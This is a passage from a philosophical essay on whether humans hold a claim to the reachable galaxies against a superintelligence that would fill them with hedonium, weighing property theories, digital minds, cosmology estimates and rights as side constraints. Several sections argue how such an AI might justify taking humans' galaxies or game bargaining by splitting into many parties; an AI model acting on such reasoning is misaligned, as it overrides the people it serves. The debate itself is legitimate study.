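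Restricting the claim to the living also makes it depend on an arbitrary date. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. About 60 million people die and 130 million are born each year, so a ten-year delay would remove about 600 million people from the list of claimants and add 1.3 billion. Someone who died in 2039 would get no share, even though a baby born a few months later could get twelve galaxies.

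Under such a rule, Mira could still inherit a galaxy from Ana. But if Ana had sold all her galaxies, Mira would have no claim against the AI. She could reasonably object that her share of something nobody made should not depend on what an ancestor did a thousand years earlier.

### A share for every copy

Giving each newcomer a share would solve Mira's problem, but it would reward whoever made the most newcomers. If eight billion people each had an equal share and Ana made eight billion digital copies of herself, she and her copies would own half the universe. Everyone else would have a reason to do the same, and the copying would stop only when each share was too small to support another copy.

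Ordinary reproduction has the same effect, but more slowly. At 1% growth a year, and ignoring travel time, eight billion people would become ten billion for every star in the Milky Way in about 2,600 years. Software can multiply much faster. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds qualified for an equal universal basic income, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive and toward what a digital mind needs. If the government instead tried to benefit everyone equally, most of the money would go to minds that are cheap to run, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

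An AI that wanted more hedonium could exploit per-person shares by creating trillions of minds that like hedonium and letting them donate their galaxies to the project. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about the law-abiding paperclip makers saw a similar weakness in any ethics that protects every individual's boundaries, because someone could mass-produce the simplest being that qualifies for protection.

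Shulman and Bostrom suggest several rules to prevent this. Governments could require parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, issue a limited number of reproductive permits, or make people who copy themselves share their vote with their copies. To test whether such rules are fair, they imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Human societies would surely restrict this, so it may be fair to place similar limits on digital minds.

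The voting rule could easily be applied to galaxies. Ana's eight billion copies would have to share her twelve galaxies, and nobody else would lose anything. The copies might object that they never agreed to so little, although each would still have about 150 stars. If the rule were applied to ordinary families, children from large families would have less than other people through no fault of their own. Bonds would make it easier for the rich to have children than for others, and permits would restrict a freedom that many people value highly.

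All these rules need a starting list of claimants, and a list drawn up today would consist almost entirely of humans. Humans would then hold most of the shares merely because they existed first, which makes it awkward for them to object when an AI takes a galaxy merely because it got there first. Their advantage may be temporary. Bostrom suggests that the number and sophistication of digital minds may be doubling about once a year. If eight million digital minds had the moral standing of a human in 2030, ten doublings would produce about eight billion by 2040. Delaying superintelligence for a decade could then cut the human share to roughly half before anyone had launched a colonizing probe.

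### Why the claim should be human

Carlsmith doubts that humans should get to exclude AIs. Yudkowsky proposes that the programmers of a superintelligence give everyone a say through humanity's extrapolated volition, rather than only themselves, for reasons that include fairness and not being a jerk. If AIs with moral standing already live alongside humans by then, Carlsmith thinks the same reasons plausibly support including them. Excluding them because they aren't human would be speciesism, while doing so because their values differ from ours would also justify excluding many humans, until the programmers might include only themselves.

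The cryptographer Wei Dai replied in the comments that humans should keep control of resources to preserve their options. He imagines that our descendants study moral philosophy for millions of years and discover what is right. By then they control only a small part of the universe, because they have let AIs with different values take the rest. They could do nothing about it if this turned out to be a moral catastrophe, whereas if they had kept the resources, they could still have shared them after concluding that they should.

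Carlsmith agreed that this matters, but answered that the programmers could use the same argument to take everything for themselves, work out what they would want on reflection, and share with the rest of humanity later if that seemed right. The argument for excluding AIs would then also be an argument for excluding nearly everyone.

Dai saw two differences. First, other people would not trust the programmers to stay uncorrupted or to share power later, so a decision to keep it would invite conflict. He added that extrapolated volition is partly an attempt not to take power away from people, while Carlsmith wants to give AIs power they don't yet have. Second, the programmers shouldn't trust themselves. Individuals and small groups who try to solve morality alone tend to become overconfident or get stuck, and Dai thinks only humanity as a whole has shown it can make lasting philosophical progress.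 He conceded that if these points don't justify giving every human equal weight, he may disagree with Yudkowsky about that.

Another commenter asked why humans should be more likely than AIs to find the right answer. Dai replied that humans have a record of philosophical progress and AIs don't. He said he would reconsider if this changed and he had some assurance that the AIs were doing real philosophy rather than learning to persuade people. He also thought morality might be partly subjective, in which case humans should follow their own conclusions.

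Dai's replies work better against the programmers than against a permissible superintelligence. Denying power to people who already have some is likely to start a conflict, but nobody yet has any power over a distant galaxy. Bostrom's permissibility model also relies on the AI being a better moral thinker than humans. Anyone who doubts that has a reason not to build the AI, but anyone who accepts it can't argue that humans should keep the galaxies because they are better philosophers. If the AI were unsure what was right, it could keep its options open by leaving galaxies unused, without giving them to anyone. The risk of making a mistake would give it a reason to wait, but wouldn't mean that it owed the galaxies to Ana.

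### Minds with stronger claims

Some digital minds might have stronger claims than humans do. Besides super-beneficiaries, Shulman and Bostrom discuss "super-patients", whose higher moral status would make their interests count for more. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks this is possible, because the mental capacities that give humans their status could exist to a superhuman degree. Others think humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed.

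A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates two possibilities: a single digital mind might have a stronger claim than a single human, or digital minds might outweigh humans only because there are more of them. The difference matters because limits on copying address the second possibility but not the first, in which one mind could deserve a thousand times a human's share.

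Neither equal division nor Otsuka's rule would give a super-beneficiary more than a human. A super-patient is harder for humans to deal with, because equal division assumes that the claimants have equal standing and a super-patient would deny that.

Shulman and Bostrom consider several ways to defend a special privilege for humans. Some theories base morality on a bargain between self-interested parties, so humans might deserve a large share while they are much more powerful than digital minds. The same reasoning would backfire once a superintelligence existed, because the AI would be the more powerful party and could claim the larger share.

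Loyalty might also justify a species in favoring its own members, much as states give more generous welfare to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression and the abuse of animals. Even if loyalty is a good reason for humans to favor humans, an AI isn't human and would need a separate reason to take their side, such as being their agent. And if loyalty comes from living and working together, a person could owe more of it to a digital assistant than to a human stranger on another continent.

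Humans have a better argument while an AI has not yet created any super-patients, because nobody with superior status is claiming a galaxy. The circularity that weakened the claim of Mira's unborn neighbors helps humans here, since the AI can't justify taking the galaxies by citing the rights of minds it hasn't made.

### Other civilizations

Minds that humans and their AIs didn't create might also have a say. Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They could be advanced civilizations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. If they have developed shared norms, he thinks humans would have both moral and self-interested reasons to respect those norms, as a visitor should follow the rules of the house.

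These norms might let a civilization use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes. Bostrom doesn't say how large that share would be, and he thinks humans shouldn't decide it alone. He lists several ways to count votes, such as one per person, one per civilization, one per joule of usable energy, or extra votes for civilizations that arose earlier. Humans would do fairly well if each civilization had one vote, at least if the AI counted as part of theirs. They would do terribly if votes went by energy, since a superintelligence could soon control nearly all of it. Bostrom thinks humans shouldn't insist on whichever scheme they find fairest.

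The comparison with the sleeping compartment fits only some members of this host. The other passengers can insist on an open window because they have to breathe the same air. A civilization too far away ever to reach or observe our galaxies has much less at stake in what happens here. Neighbors that could reach the same galaxies would be rival claimants, but Bostrom thinks it far from certain that there are any, even in the observable universe. The operators of a simulation would be more like owners than fellow passengers, and everyone else would probably have to accept their rules.

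A superintelligence that took these possibilities seriously would have a reason to be modest about its own plans, but this doesn't necessarily help humans. If aliens have a claim to some of the galaxies, both the AI and humans should hold back for their sake.

### Would hedonium have a claim?

If hedonium consists of happy minds, the AI might try to give those minds the galaxies. Whether they could hold a claim depends on what they are like. Feinberg thinks interests are made of desires and aims, which require at least simple beliefs. A mind that only felt bliss, and never wanted or expected anything, would have no interests on this view. But Feinberg also says a newborn's ability to feel pain may be enough to give it an interest and a right, although it has hardly any beliefs. It isn't obvious why the ability to feel pleasure wouldn't be enough too. On the choice theory, a mind that only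 felt bliss couldn't hold a claim, because it couldn't demand or waive anything.

Carlsmith's test would exclude pure bliss for a different reason. He is unusually willing to respect AIs that may not be conscious, and his best guess is that what matters is something like being a sophisticated agent that others could cooperate with. Hedonium could be intensely conscious without being anything like such an agent. A hedonist would instead rank blissful matter above a sophisticated agent that feels nothing.

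Even if hedonium qualified, nobody would know how many shares to give it. Shulman and Bostrom explain that the best size for a happy mind depends on how its well-being grows with the resources needed to build it. Tiny minds are the most efficient if well-being grows more slowly than resources, while a few giant ones are if it grows faster. The same galaxy could therefore contain a single claimant or trillions of trillions, and an AI that had to give each mind an equal share could choose the number that suited it.

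None of these minds would exist when the AI first decided what to do with a galaxy. On Feinberg's view, they would have no right to come into existence, so they couldn't demand that the AI take the galaxy for them. They might well have a right not to be destroyed, but only after the AI had created them. Some philosophers might say that minds that would have been happy have a complaint if nobody creates them, but then the billions of trillions of humans who could have lived in the same galaxies would have the same complaint.

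## How much of the reachable universe the claim would reserve

Bostrom's figure of a hundred billion galaxies is probably too high. Later estimates of the number of galaxies a probe could reach run from about a hundred million, if the probe is slow, to twenty billion. If there are twenty billion, equal division among eight billion people would give Ana two and a half galaxies instead of twelve. A preserve the size of the Milky Way would still take only one twenty-billionth of the galaxies the AI could reach.

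The fourth premise of the argument for a larger claim is that the right covers most of the reachable resources. Some theories entitle people to a fixed amount, such as enough to live on, and others to a fraction of the total. A fixed amount could be a large or tiny part of the total, so it helps to know how large the total is.

### The galaxies within reach

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how far anything leaving Earth today could get. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light could reach only the galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years of us. Ord estimates that this region contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, and rounds the number to twenty billion because the count is uncertain. These are less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe.

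Probes would be slower than light. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) imagine a launcher near the Sun that fires probes at distant galaxies. The probes coast for nearly the whole journey and brake when they arrive. They could reach about 4.1 billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light, about 760 million at 80%, and 116 million at 50%. These figures are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. At Ord's density, the region their fastest probes could reach would contain about nine billion galaxies. Most of the remaining difference is because a coasting probe loses speed as space expands.

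Twenty billion is therefore an upper limit. Ord finds that about three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the total. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, a hundred million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, the only galaxies still within reach would be the 55 in the Local Group, which includes our own and is held together by gravity.

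An AI that waited one year would thus lose three times what it would lose by giving humans the Milky Way. It would lose about thirty galaxies in a ten-year delay like the one in *AI 2040*, and about three thousand, or 0.000015% of the total, in a thousand years of negotiation. So the expansion of space is a weak reason for taking galaxies before people have agreed how to divide them.

The energy that stars radiate during a delay is also a weak reason to hurry. Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. A civilization that could release more of the energy in matter, for example by dropping it into black holes, would lose little by waiting. The risk that someone less scrupulous will reach the stars first is a better reason to hurry.

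Ord's account also suggests that one galaxy is too small for a preserve. The Milky Way and Andromeda will eventually merge, and the smaller galaxies of the Local Group will join them later. If the AI had turned Andromeda into hedonium, the preserve would collide with it. Reserving the whole Local Group would avoid this and would take up about one part in 360 million of the reachable universe. Once cosmic expansion had cut the group off, nothing outside could interfere with it.

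### If dark energy is fading

These numbers rest on the assumption that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps the same density forever. Recent surveys of galaxies and exploding stars suggest that it may be weakening. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, put the combined evidence at 3.2 to 3.4 sigma, down from 4.2 before astronomers improved the supernova data. Sigma measures how surprising the data would be if dark energy were constant, and the usual threshold for a discovery is 5. They report that 3.2 sigma amounts to odds of only about five to one in favor of a change.

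Cosmologists disagree about the evidence that dark energy is changing. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who is very convinced by the result, and George Efstathiou of Cambridge, who is confident that the survey team has misinterpreted it. The evidence doesn't seem to depend on overly optimistic error estimates. When *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (2026) loosens those estimates, the preference for changing dark energy falls only from 3.15 to 3.07 sigma. But the evidence may depend on how much light the early universe scattered. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) finds less than 2 sigma of evidence for any change if the early universe scattered more light than the standard analysis assumes.

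If the weakening is real and continues, the universe could follow Lahav and Shah's illustration, in which matter dominates again in about six billion years and the expansion rate declines toward zero. Ord explains that if the expansion stopped accelerating in this way, travelers could eventually reach an unlimited number of galaxies.

This might help the AI more than Ana. Reachable galaxies would then be like Locke's river, and the AI could take twenty billion and leave another twenty billion for others. But the ones it left would be further away, and probably not as good. Ord notes that most matter may decay before anyone reaches the most distant places, and that an expanding civilization would eventually meet others, leaving each with a finite region.

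In other models, the universe ends before all the reachable galaxies can be reached. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, fit the observations with a model in which the universe collapses 33 billion years after the Big Bang, or about 19 billion years from now. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) also considers a "Big Rip", in which dark energy regains its strength and the expansion tears everything apart. Under Ord's standard assumptions, even light needs about thirty billion years to reach half of the twenty billion galaxies, so an early end could make many of them useless to everyone.

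Basing the size of the claim on any of these forecasts would be rash. Turner (2025), in *ΛCDM*, warns that the formula most often used to describe changing dark energy isn't based on a physical theory and can imply unphysical behavior. Turner adds that constant dark energy still fits the data well. Twenty billion remains the best working figure, although the true number could be far larger.

### What people would want the galaxies for

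If the claim rests on people's interests, as on Raz's theory of rights, much depends on what they would do with so many galaxies.

Meeting people's needs and comforts would require very little of the reachable universe. By Ord's estimate, humanity controls about 12 trillion watts of power, and the Sun emits more than thirty trillion times as much. If eight billion people divided the light of the Milky Way equally, each would have the output of about twelve Suns. Even if there were a trillion people, each could use trillions of times as much power as all of humanity does today.

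Expansion would also make extinction less likely. Armstrong and Sandberg observe that a civilization confined to one galaxy remains vulnerable to internal war. Ord compares a civilization with many independent settlements to a species, which can outlive any of its members. This is a good reason to have more than one settlement, but the protection doesn't require billions. If each settlement had an independent 50% chance of dying out, the chance of forty all dying out would be less than one in a trillion. Even if each had a 99% chance of dying out, about 2,750 settlements would provide the same protection. More settlements would do little against a danger that could strike all of them at once, such as a hostile superintelligence.

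Self-determination may require having territory, not just receiving what it produces. Suppose the AI offered to send Ana everything her galaxy could yield, in any form she liked. She would be rich, but she and her friends couldn't found a society there, make its laws or decide which worlds to leave wild. A nation that gave up its country for a generous income would have a similar complaint. If the claim protects self-determination in this sense, the AI can't satisfy it by sending resources.

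The territory people would need depends on which groups should govern themselves. If each of roughly two hundred countries received a cluster of 55 galaxies, like the Local Group, they would need 11,000 galaxies in total, or about 0.00006% of those within reach. The expansion of the universe would eventually separate the clusters, so no country could invade another. Smaller groups may want the same protection. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that some people, criminal or oppressed, would try to escape from whoever dominates their civilization.

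Twenty billion galaxies would make about 360 million clusters of this size, or one for every 22 people. But 22 people probably don't need 55 galaxies to govern themselves. The Milky Way alone has about thirty stars for every living person, so even someone who wanted to be a country of one could have several solar systems there, though they would have neighbors, as countries do now.

Years of life are a more promising basis for a large claim. The 2026 reply to *AI 2040* contrasts them with luxuries such as a bigger mansion, where each addition is worth less than the last. On this view, a thousand galaxies could keep a person alive and thinking for about a thousand times as long as one, because they contain about a thousand times as much usable energy.

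People could live extraordinarily long lives whether they shared only the Milky Way or all the reachable galaxies. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of an earlier chapter of Bostrom's book, gives his estimate that the resources within reach could support at least 10⁵⁸ human lives run on computers. Spread evenly over twenty billion galaxies, that would be 5 × 10⁴⁷ lives in each. If eight billion people shared the Milky Way, each could live through about 6 × 10³⁷ ordinary lifetimes, one after another. If they shared all the galaxies, each could live through about 10⁴⁸.

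The difference could still matter to someone. Suppose Ana is still enjoying her life after 6 × 10³⁷ lifetimes and has to die because the AI used the remaining energy for something else. She seems to lose as much as anyone else who dies while life is still good. If each additional year is worth as much to her as the last, her interest in the ten-billionth galaxy is as strong as her interest in the first. If the AI owed her the first galaxy because it would lengthen her life, it would be difficult to justify denying her the rest.

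However, the reply mainly objects to inequality among humans, with some people living far longer than others because they were rich when advanced AI arrived. An AI that divided the Milky Way equally among humans and used the other galaxies for hedonium would not cause this inequality. Ana could still complain that she was dying earlier than necessary, but not that luckier people were outliving her.

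Distance also limits how many galaxies can prolong one life. To use a distant galaxy's energy at home, Ana would have to send a probe to bring the fuel back. Ord calculates that nothing can travel more than halfway to the edge of the reachable universe and still return. The region within that distance contains about two billion galaxies, or a tenth of the total, which is a generous upper limit on what people could gather in one place. To use the rest, they would have to move there, and most of them would then lose touch with one another forever. So the lifespan argument might justify reserving a tenth of the galaxies for people who want to stay together, but it could justify reserving nearly all of them only for people willing to scatter.

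Waiting to use energy might lengthen Ana's life more than extra galaxies would. Erasing information takes less energy in colder surroundings, and by Ord's figures, the universe will be around a trillion times colder in 500 billion years. The same energy might then support a trillion times as much computation. If so, someone who saved one galaxy until then could live fifty times as long as someone who used up all twenty billion now. Ord notes that other researchers have questioned this strategy, and that computers may never work reliably at such temperatures. Waiting also wouldn't make the benefit of more galaxies level off, since someone who saved a thousand galaxies would still outlive someone who saved one.

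Some people have goals that could take up any number of galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg mention certain religious groups and utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe. The utilitarians would have little to complain about if the AI spread at least as much value as they would have. A group that wanted a temple in every galaxy would have a stronger complaint, but so would a group that wanted every galaxy left untouched. The AI couldn't satisfy both, so wanting the whole universe can't be enough to give anyone a right to it.

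### What humans would have reached on their own

Another approach is to measure the claim by which galaxies the AI took from people, regardless of what people would do with them. Like Ben, who stripped the island before Ana could row there, the AI might owe latecomers whatever they would have reached without it.

Suppose human probes and the AI's probes leave at the same time. The human ones travel at a constant 50% of the speed of light, and the AI's at 99%. Ord shows that the distance a probe can ultimately cover is proportional to its speed, provided it keeps that speed up. Human probes would therefore get about 51% as far as the AI's. At this scale, galaxies are fairly evenly distributed, so the number within reach depends on the volume of space, which grows with the cube of the distance:

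(0.5 ÷ 0.99)³ ≈ 0.13

Humans would have reached about 13% as many galaxies as the AI can, or roughly 2.5 billion.

These speeds correspond to different engines in Armstrong and Sandberg's designs. A probe has to carry enough fuel to stop, and they calculate that one using nuclear fission could brake from 50% of the speed of light, one using nuclear fusion from 80%, and one using antimatter from 99%. The 13% figure assumes that the AI can use antimatter while humans never get beyond fission. Humans would need about 79% of the AI's speed to reach half as many galaxies as it does. Fusion would let them reach about 53% as many, so a single advance in engineering could raise the figure from 13% to more than half.

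Assuming constant speed overstates how far slow probes would get, though. A coasting probe loses momentum as space expands, and slower probes lose a much larger share of their speed. By the time distances between galaxies have doubled, a probe launched at 99% of the speed of light is still moving at about 96%, but one launched at 50% has slowed to about 28%. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for coasting probes, fission-powered humans would reach only 2.8% as many galaxies as the AI, and fusion-powered humans about 18%. To maintain their speed, the probes would have to keep firing their engines, or stop in galaxies along the way and accelerate again.

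A late start would matter little because galaxies pass out of reach slowly. If humans set out a million years after the AI, their share at constant speed would still be about 13%. With a delay of a billion years it would be about 10%, and with ten billion years a little under 3%. If they waited 150 billion years, they would have only the Local Group.

Humans might have destroyed themselves or lost interest before leaving, in which case they would have no claim of this kind to any other galaxy. The AI couldn't be certain whether they would have left, but it could reserve galaxies in proportion to the chance that they would have. A 10% chance would give them about 250 million galaxies. Even a one-in-a-million chance would give them 2,500, far more than the preserve.

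The hardest part of the calculation is deciding what humans could have done "without the AI". Armstrong and Sandberg's probes rely on AI to build copies of themselves when they arrive. If using that AI counts as help, humans would have had to travel in person, which Ord thinks would be particularly difficult, and they might never have left the Milky Way. If humans may use ordinary AI but not superintelligence, 13% is a reasonable guess. But if a superintelligence that humans built counts as their own tool, much as Locke counted his servant's labor as his own, humans could have reached everything the AI can.

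### The human share, case by case

The table below shows how much humans could claim under each of these theories. It assumes twenty billion equally valuable galaxies and eight billion living people. The preserve is one galaxy, so the middle column also gives each claim's size as a multiple of the preserve.

| Basis of the claim | Galaxies for humans | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Basic needs of living people | Less than 1 | Less than 0.000000005% |
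| Compensation under Nozick's proviso | Possibly none | Possibly 0% |
| Equal division among living people only | 20 billion | 100% |
| Equal division among living people and a trillion digital minds | About 160 million | About 0.8% |
| Joint ownership, with one veto for humanity | 0.9 to 10 billion | About 5% to 50% |
| Joint ownership, with a veto for each person | Nearly 20 billion | Nearly 100% |
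| What humans would have reached unaided, at 50% of the speed of light against the AI's 99% | About 2.5 billion | About 13% |

Only claims based on basic needs or Nozick's proviso would let the AI offer humanity no more than the preserve, and the AI might meet the proviso by providing medicine instead of galaxies. A claim based on need could become very large if the population grew. But at today's rate of energy use per person, humanity would need half the starlight in the reachable universe only if it grew to about 10⁴³ people, which could happen only if the AI left room for them.

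The other claims are far larger than the preserve, even when they fall far short of half. If humans had to share with a trillion digital minds, each person would still get about a fiftieth of a galaxy, with at least a billion stars. So even if the fourth premise is false, humans could still be owed far more than the Milky Way. To defend the preserve as fair, and not just generous, the AI would have to show that humans have no claim to a share, or that their claim covers only what they need.

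If the reachable universe were divided equally among all claimants, the eight billion humans would get more than half only if there were fewer than eight billion others. If the number of digital minds doubled every year, it would grow from eight billion to a trillion in about seven years, and the human share would fall from half to 0.8%.

Under joint ownership, the result depends on how many parties have a veto. If humanity bargains as one party, Nash's formula gives it at most half of the reachable universe, and far less if people are easily satisfied. If eight billion people each have a veto, the AI would get fewer than sixty galaxies, however easily people are satisfied. But the AI could respond by splitting into billions of separate bargainers, so this huge human share depends almost entirely on a rule about who counts as one party.

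The share based on unaided travel exceeds half only if human probes could sustain at least 79% of the AI's speed. Even then, other claimants could bring it back below half. Suppose that with fusion engines, humans would have reached 53% of the galaxies the AI can reach, but a billion digital minds each have as strong a claim to that portion as each human does. The eight billion humans would keep eight ninths of it, or about 47% of what the AI can reach, which is about nine billion galaxies.

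## Whether the claim could be overridden or waived

Several theories of property would give humans billions of galaxies. A permissible superintelligence could still take them if something more important overrode the human claim, or if the people who held the claim gave it up. The argument's fifth premise is that the claim is neither overridden nor waived.

### Rights as side constraints

Nozick takes one of the strictest views of whether good consequences can justify violating a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* traces it to his reply to an argument for utilitarianism. He rejects the argument that, because a person can sensibly accept some pain now to avoid worse pain later, it is just as sensible for some people to bear costs that benefit others more. Society, he answers, isn't a larger person who bears the cost and gets the benefit.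 If the AI takes something from Ana to please a trillion other minds, their gain doesn't compensate anyone for her loss.

He therefore treats rights as side constraints, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. You may not kill an innocent person, even if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three others. Likewise, if Ana has a right to a galaxy, the AI may not take it to make hedonium, or even to stop another AI from taking three other people's galaxies.

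Side constraints protect only the rights people already have. Critics of utilitarianism often describe a surgeon who kills a healthy patient and uses his organs to save five others. The surgeon needs the patient's body, which plainly belongs to the patient. The AI doesn't need Ana, and could make the same hedonium if she had never been born. Whether it sacrifices her for others depends on whether some part of the galaxies was hers to begin with.

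Nozick also leaves open, in a footnote, whether people may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". His argument may not justify even that much strictness. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* moves illicitly from "to some extent" to "entirely". So even if Ana is more than a resource for other minds, and a small gain to them can't justify taking her galaxy, a large enough gain might.

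### How much good would be enough

Philosophers who believe in side constraints respond to catastrophes in two main ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007). Absolutists think some acts are wrong however bad the consequences of refraining. Threshold deontologists think rights prevail only until the consequences of respecting them become dire enough. On this view, it might be wrong to torture an innocent person to save two lives but permissible to do so to save a thousand. In one version, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so stepping on a snail takes much less justification than stepping on a baby.

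Taking a spare galaxy from someone who has another is a much smaller wrong than torture, so the threshold of good needed to justify it should be lower. The potential good is also very large. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that advanced technology could get 10⁴² computing operations per second out of one star. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so one star could run 10²⁵ human minds at once. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom calculates that each century of delay in settling it loses about 10³⁸ possible lives, or 10²⁹ a second. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans, the loss would exceed ten trillion lives a second.

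At the same rate, one galaxy of a hundred billion stars could support 10³⁶ lives per century, and half of the twenty billion reachable galaxies could support 10⁴⁶. If enough good can override a right, the good from a single galaxy would probably be enough to override Ana's.

Even if humans got half as much value out of each of their galaxies as the AI would, the value lost by leaving the galaxies to them would still be far above any threshold that philosophers have discussed for overriding a moral claim.

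Ana's defenders have a better reply, which is that thresholds are normally about preventing disasters. You may break into a stranger's boathouse to rescue a drowning child, but not to hold a party, even if the guests' pleasure would far outweigh the stranger's annoyance. An AI that leaves a galaxy empty isn't failing to rescue anyone. This reply seems right for one galaxy but less secure for ten billion. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes extinction and anything that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. If humans took most of the galaxies and wasted them, he could reasonably call that a disaster.

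Thresholds also have problems. Nobody has a good explanation of why the line should fall at a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. Applied to galaxies, a threshold could have absurd effects. Suppose the AI may violate property rights only if this produces at least a thousand galaxies' worth of hedonium. It may not take just Ana's equal share of two and a half galaxies, or any other one person's share, but it may take everybody's at once. Whether it wronged Ana would then depend on how many other people's shares it took at the same time.

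### Häggström's objection

Bostrom defended the preserve partly by arguing that the AI could still achieve nearly as much good. Häggström thinks measuring the loss as a fraction is a mistake. He imagines that the Milky Way could hold 10²⁴ beings who thrive for trillions of years, or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones for about as long. Choosing the preserve makes no difference outside the Milky Way, so in his view nothing outside it can help justify the choice, just as a murderer can't excuse himself by pointing out that more than seven billion other people are alive and well.

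By Häggström's numbers, someone who chose the preserve would do far more wrong than anyone on Earth has ever done. He admits he shares Bostrom's preference for it and might be tempted by the argument from fractions too. His only objection is that the choice is inconsistent with placing great weight on morality.

His objection would be much stronger if humans took most of the galaxies. If they kept ten billion, the number of missing beings would rise from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁵⁵. Bostrom's defense would also fail by its own standard, because the AI would lose half its hedonium instead of one part in twenty billion.

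But Häggström is asking what follows if hedonistic utilitarianism is true. If people have rights, his comparison with murder also counts against the AI, which can't excuse robbing Ana by pointing to happiness elsewhere. People can also have a right to do something wrong. A miser who gives nothing to charity may be behaving terribly, but his neighbors still aren't entitled to take his money. Likewise, Ana might be selfish to keep a galaxy that could hold so much joy, but the AI might still have to let her keep it.

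### Happy minds that never exist

If humans kept the galaxies, Häggström's 10⁵⁵ happy beings would never exist, and it is hard to see who would be wronged. Many people think we have a moral reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but no similar reason to create someone just because they would be happy. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry.

Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes an explanation of the asymmetry that goes back to Parfit. If morality is about avoiding reasonable complaints, creating a miserable person is wrong because that person could complain, but someone who never exists can't complain. On this view, the AI wrongs Ana if it takes her galaxy and wrongs nobody if it leaves the galaxy empty, so nobody has a claim that competes with hers.

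Ordinary cases support this. Suppose a couple would have a happy child only if they could build on your garden. Hardly anyone thinks they may seize it for that reason, although a whole life is worth far more than a garden.

Bostrom describes a related view, "person-affecting" utilitarianism, that lowers the stakes by counting only people who exist or will exist. On this view, it is no loss if possible people never exist. If nobody alive today could live to use the galaxies, extinction would be bad mainly because it cut about forty years from each existing life. Bostrom thinks this would be a terrible disaster, but one roughly comparable to poverty or disease. If living people could survive to use the galaxies, extinction might deprive them of billions of years of experience. An AI that held this view would therefore have a reason to give galaxies to people like Ana even if they had no right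 to them.

The weak point is the assumption that complaints matter and gratitude doesn't. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer mentions the objection that person-affecting views rely on this assumption. If the complaint of one miserable person is a reason not to create them, it seems odd that the gratitude of 10³⁶ happy people should count for nothing.

Aaron illustrates the difficulty with a choice between creating a person who will live thirty happy years and creating a different person who will live seventy. The first person could not complain about being created, since the alternative was never to exist. Yet it seems better to create the second. So there appear to be moral reasons that don't depend on anyone's complaint, and the AI's reason to make hedonium could be one of them. On this impersonal view, the absence of happiness is a loss even when nobody is worse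 off for it.

Defenders of the asymmetry have tried to explain such cases without accepting a duty to fill the universe with happy minds. In Aaron's theory, we have reasons to prevent what is bad for people but none to promote what is good for them. The shorter life is worse because it leaves more of a human being's potential unfulfilled, which Aaron counts as a misfortune. An AI that accepted this theory would have no reason to make hedonium. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, holds that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existing. *Against conditional beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that many consider this the best available defense, but argues that Frick conflates two distinctions. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find his account more plausible than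 earlier ones but note that the asymmetry has been surprisingly hard to defend.

Ana may not need so strong a version. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) discusses a weaker asymmetry, on which nobody is required to create additional good lives. The AI could still have some reason to make happy minds. But a reason too weak to require anything of the AI is probably also too weak to justify violating someone's right.

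Another way to resist the argument from huge numbers is to deny that benefits to different people add up. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that plausible doubts of this kind conflict with longtermism, the view that we have compelling reason to prefer actions that help people in the very far future. These doubts help Ana less than one might expect, because if we compare her with one hedonium mind at a time, she loses a galaxy she may not need, while the mind loses its whole existence. Her loss is smaller unless the asymmetry keeps the mind's loss from counting.

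### Why a maximizer would not need an override

A consistent maximizing consequentialist rejects the first premise, so on this view there is no right that could be overridden. The AI should leave galaxies to humans only if doing so has the best consequences.

A consequentialist could count violations of rights as bad in themselves, along with pain. But then the AI should take Ana's galaxy whenever doing so would prevent two similar thefts or produce enough pleasure to compensate. Adopting a general rule against taking other people's galaxies wouldn't help much. People follow rules partly because they are bad at predicting consequences, and a superintelligence would predict them much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that consequentialist rules can't adequately explain why the victim of a violation has a personal complaint, which Ana's claim-right is supposed to give her.

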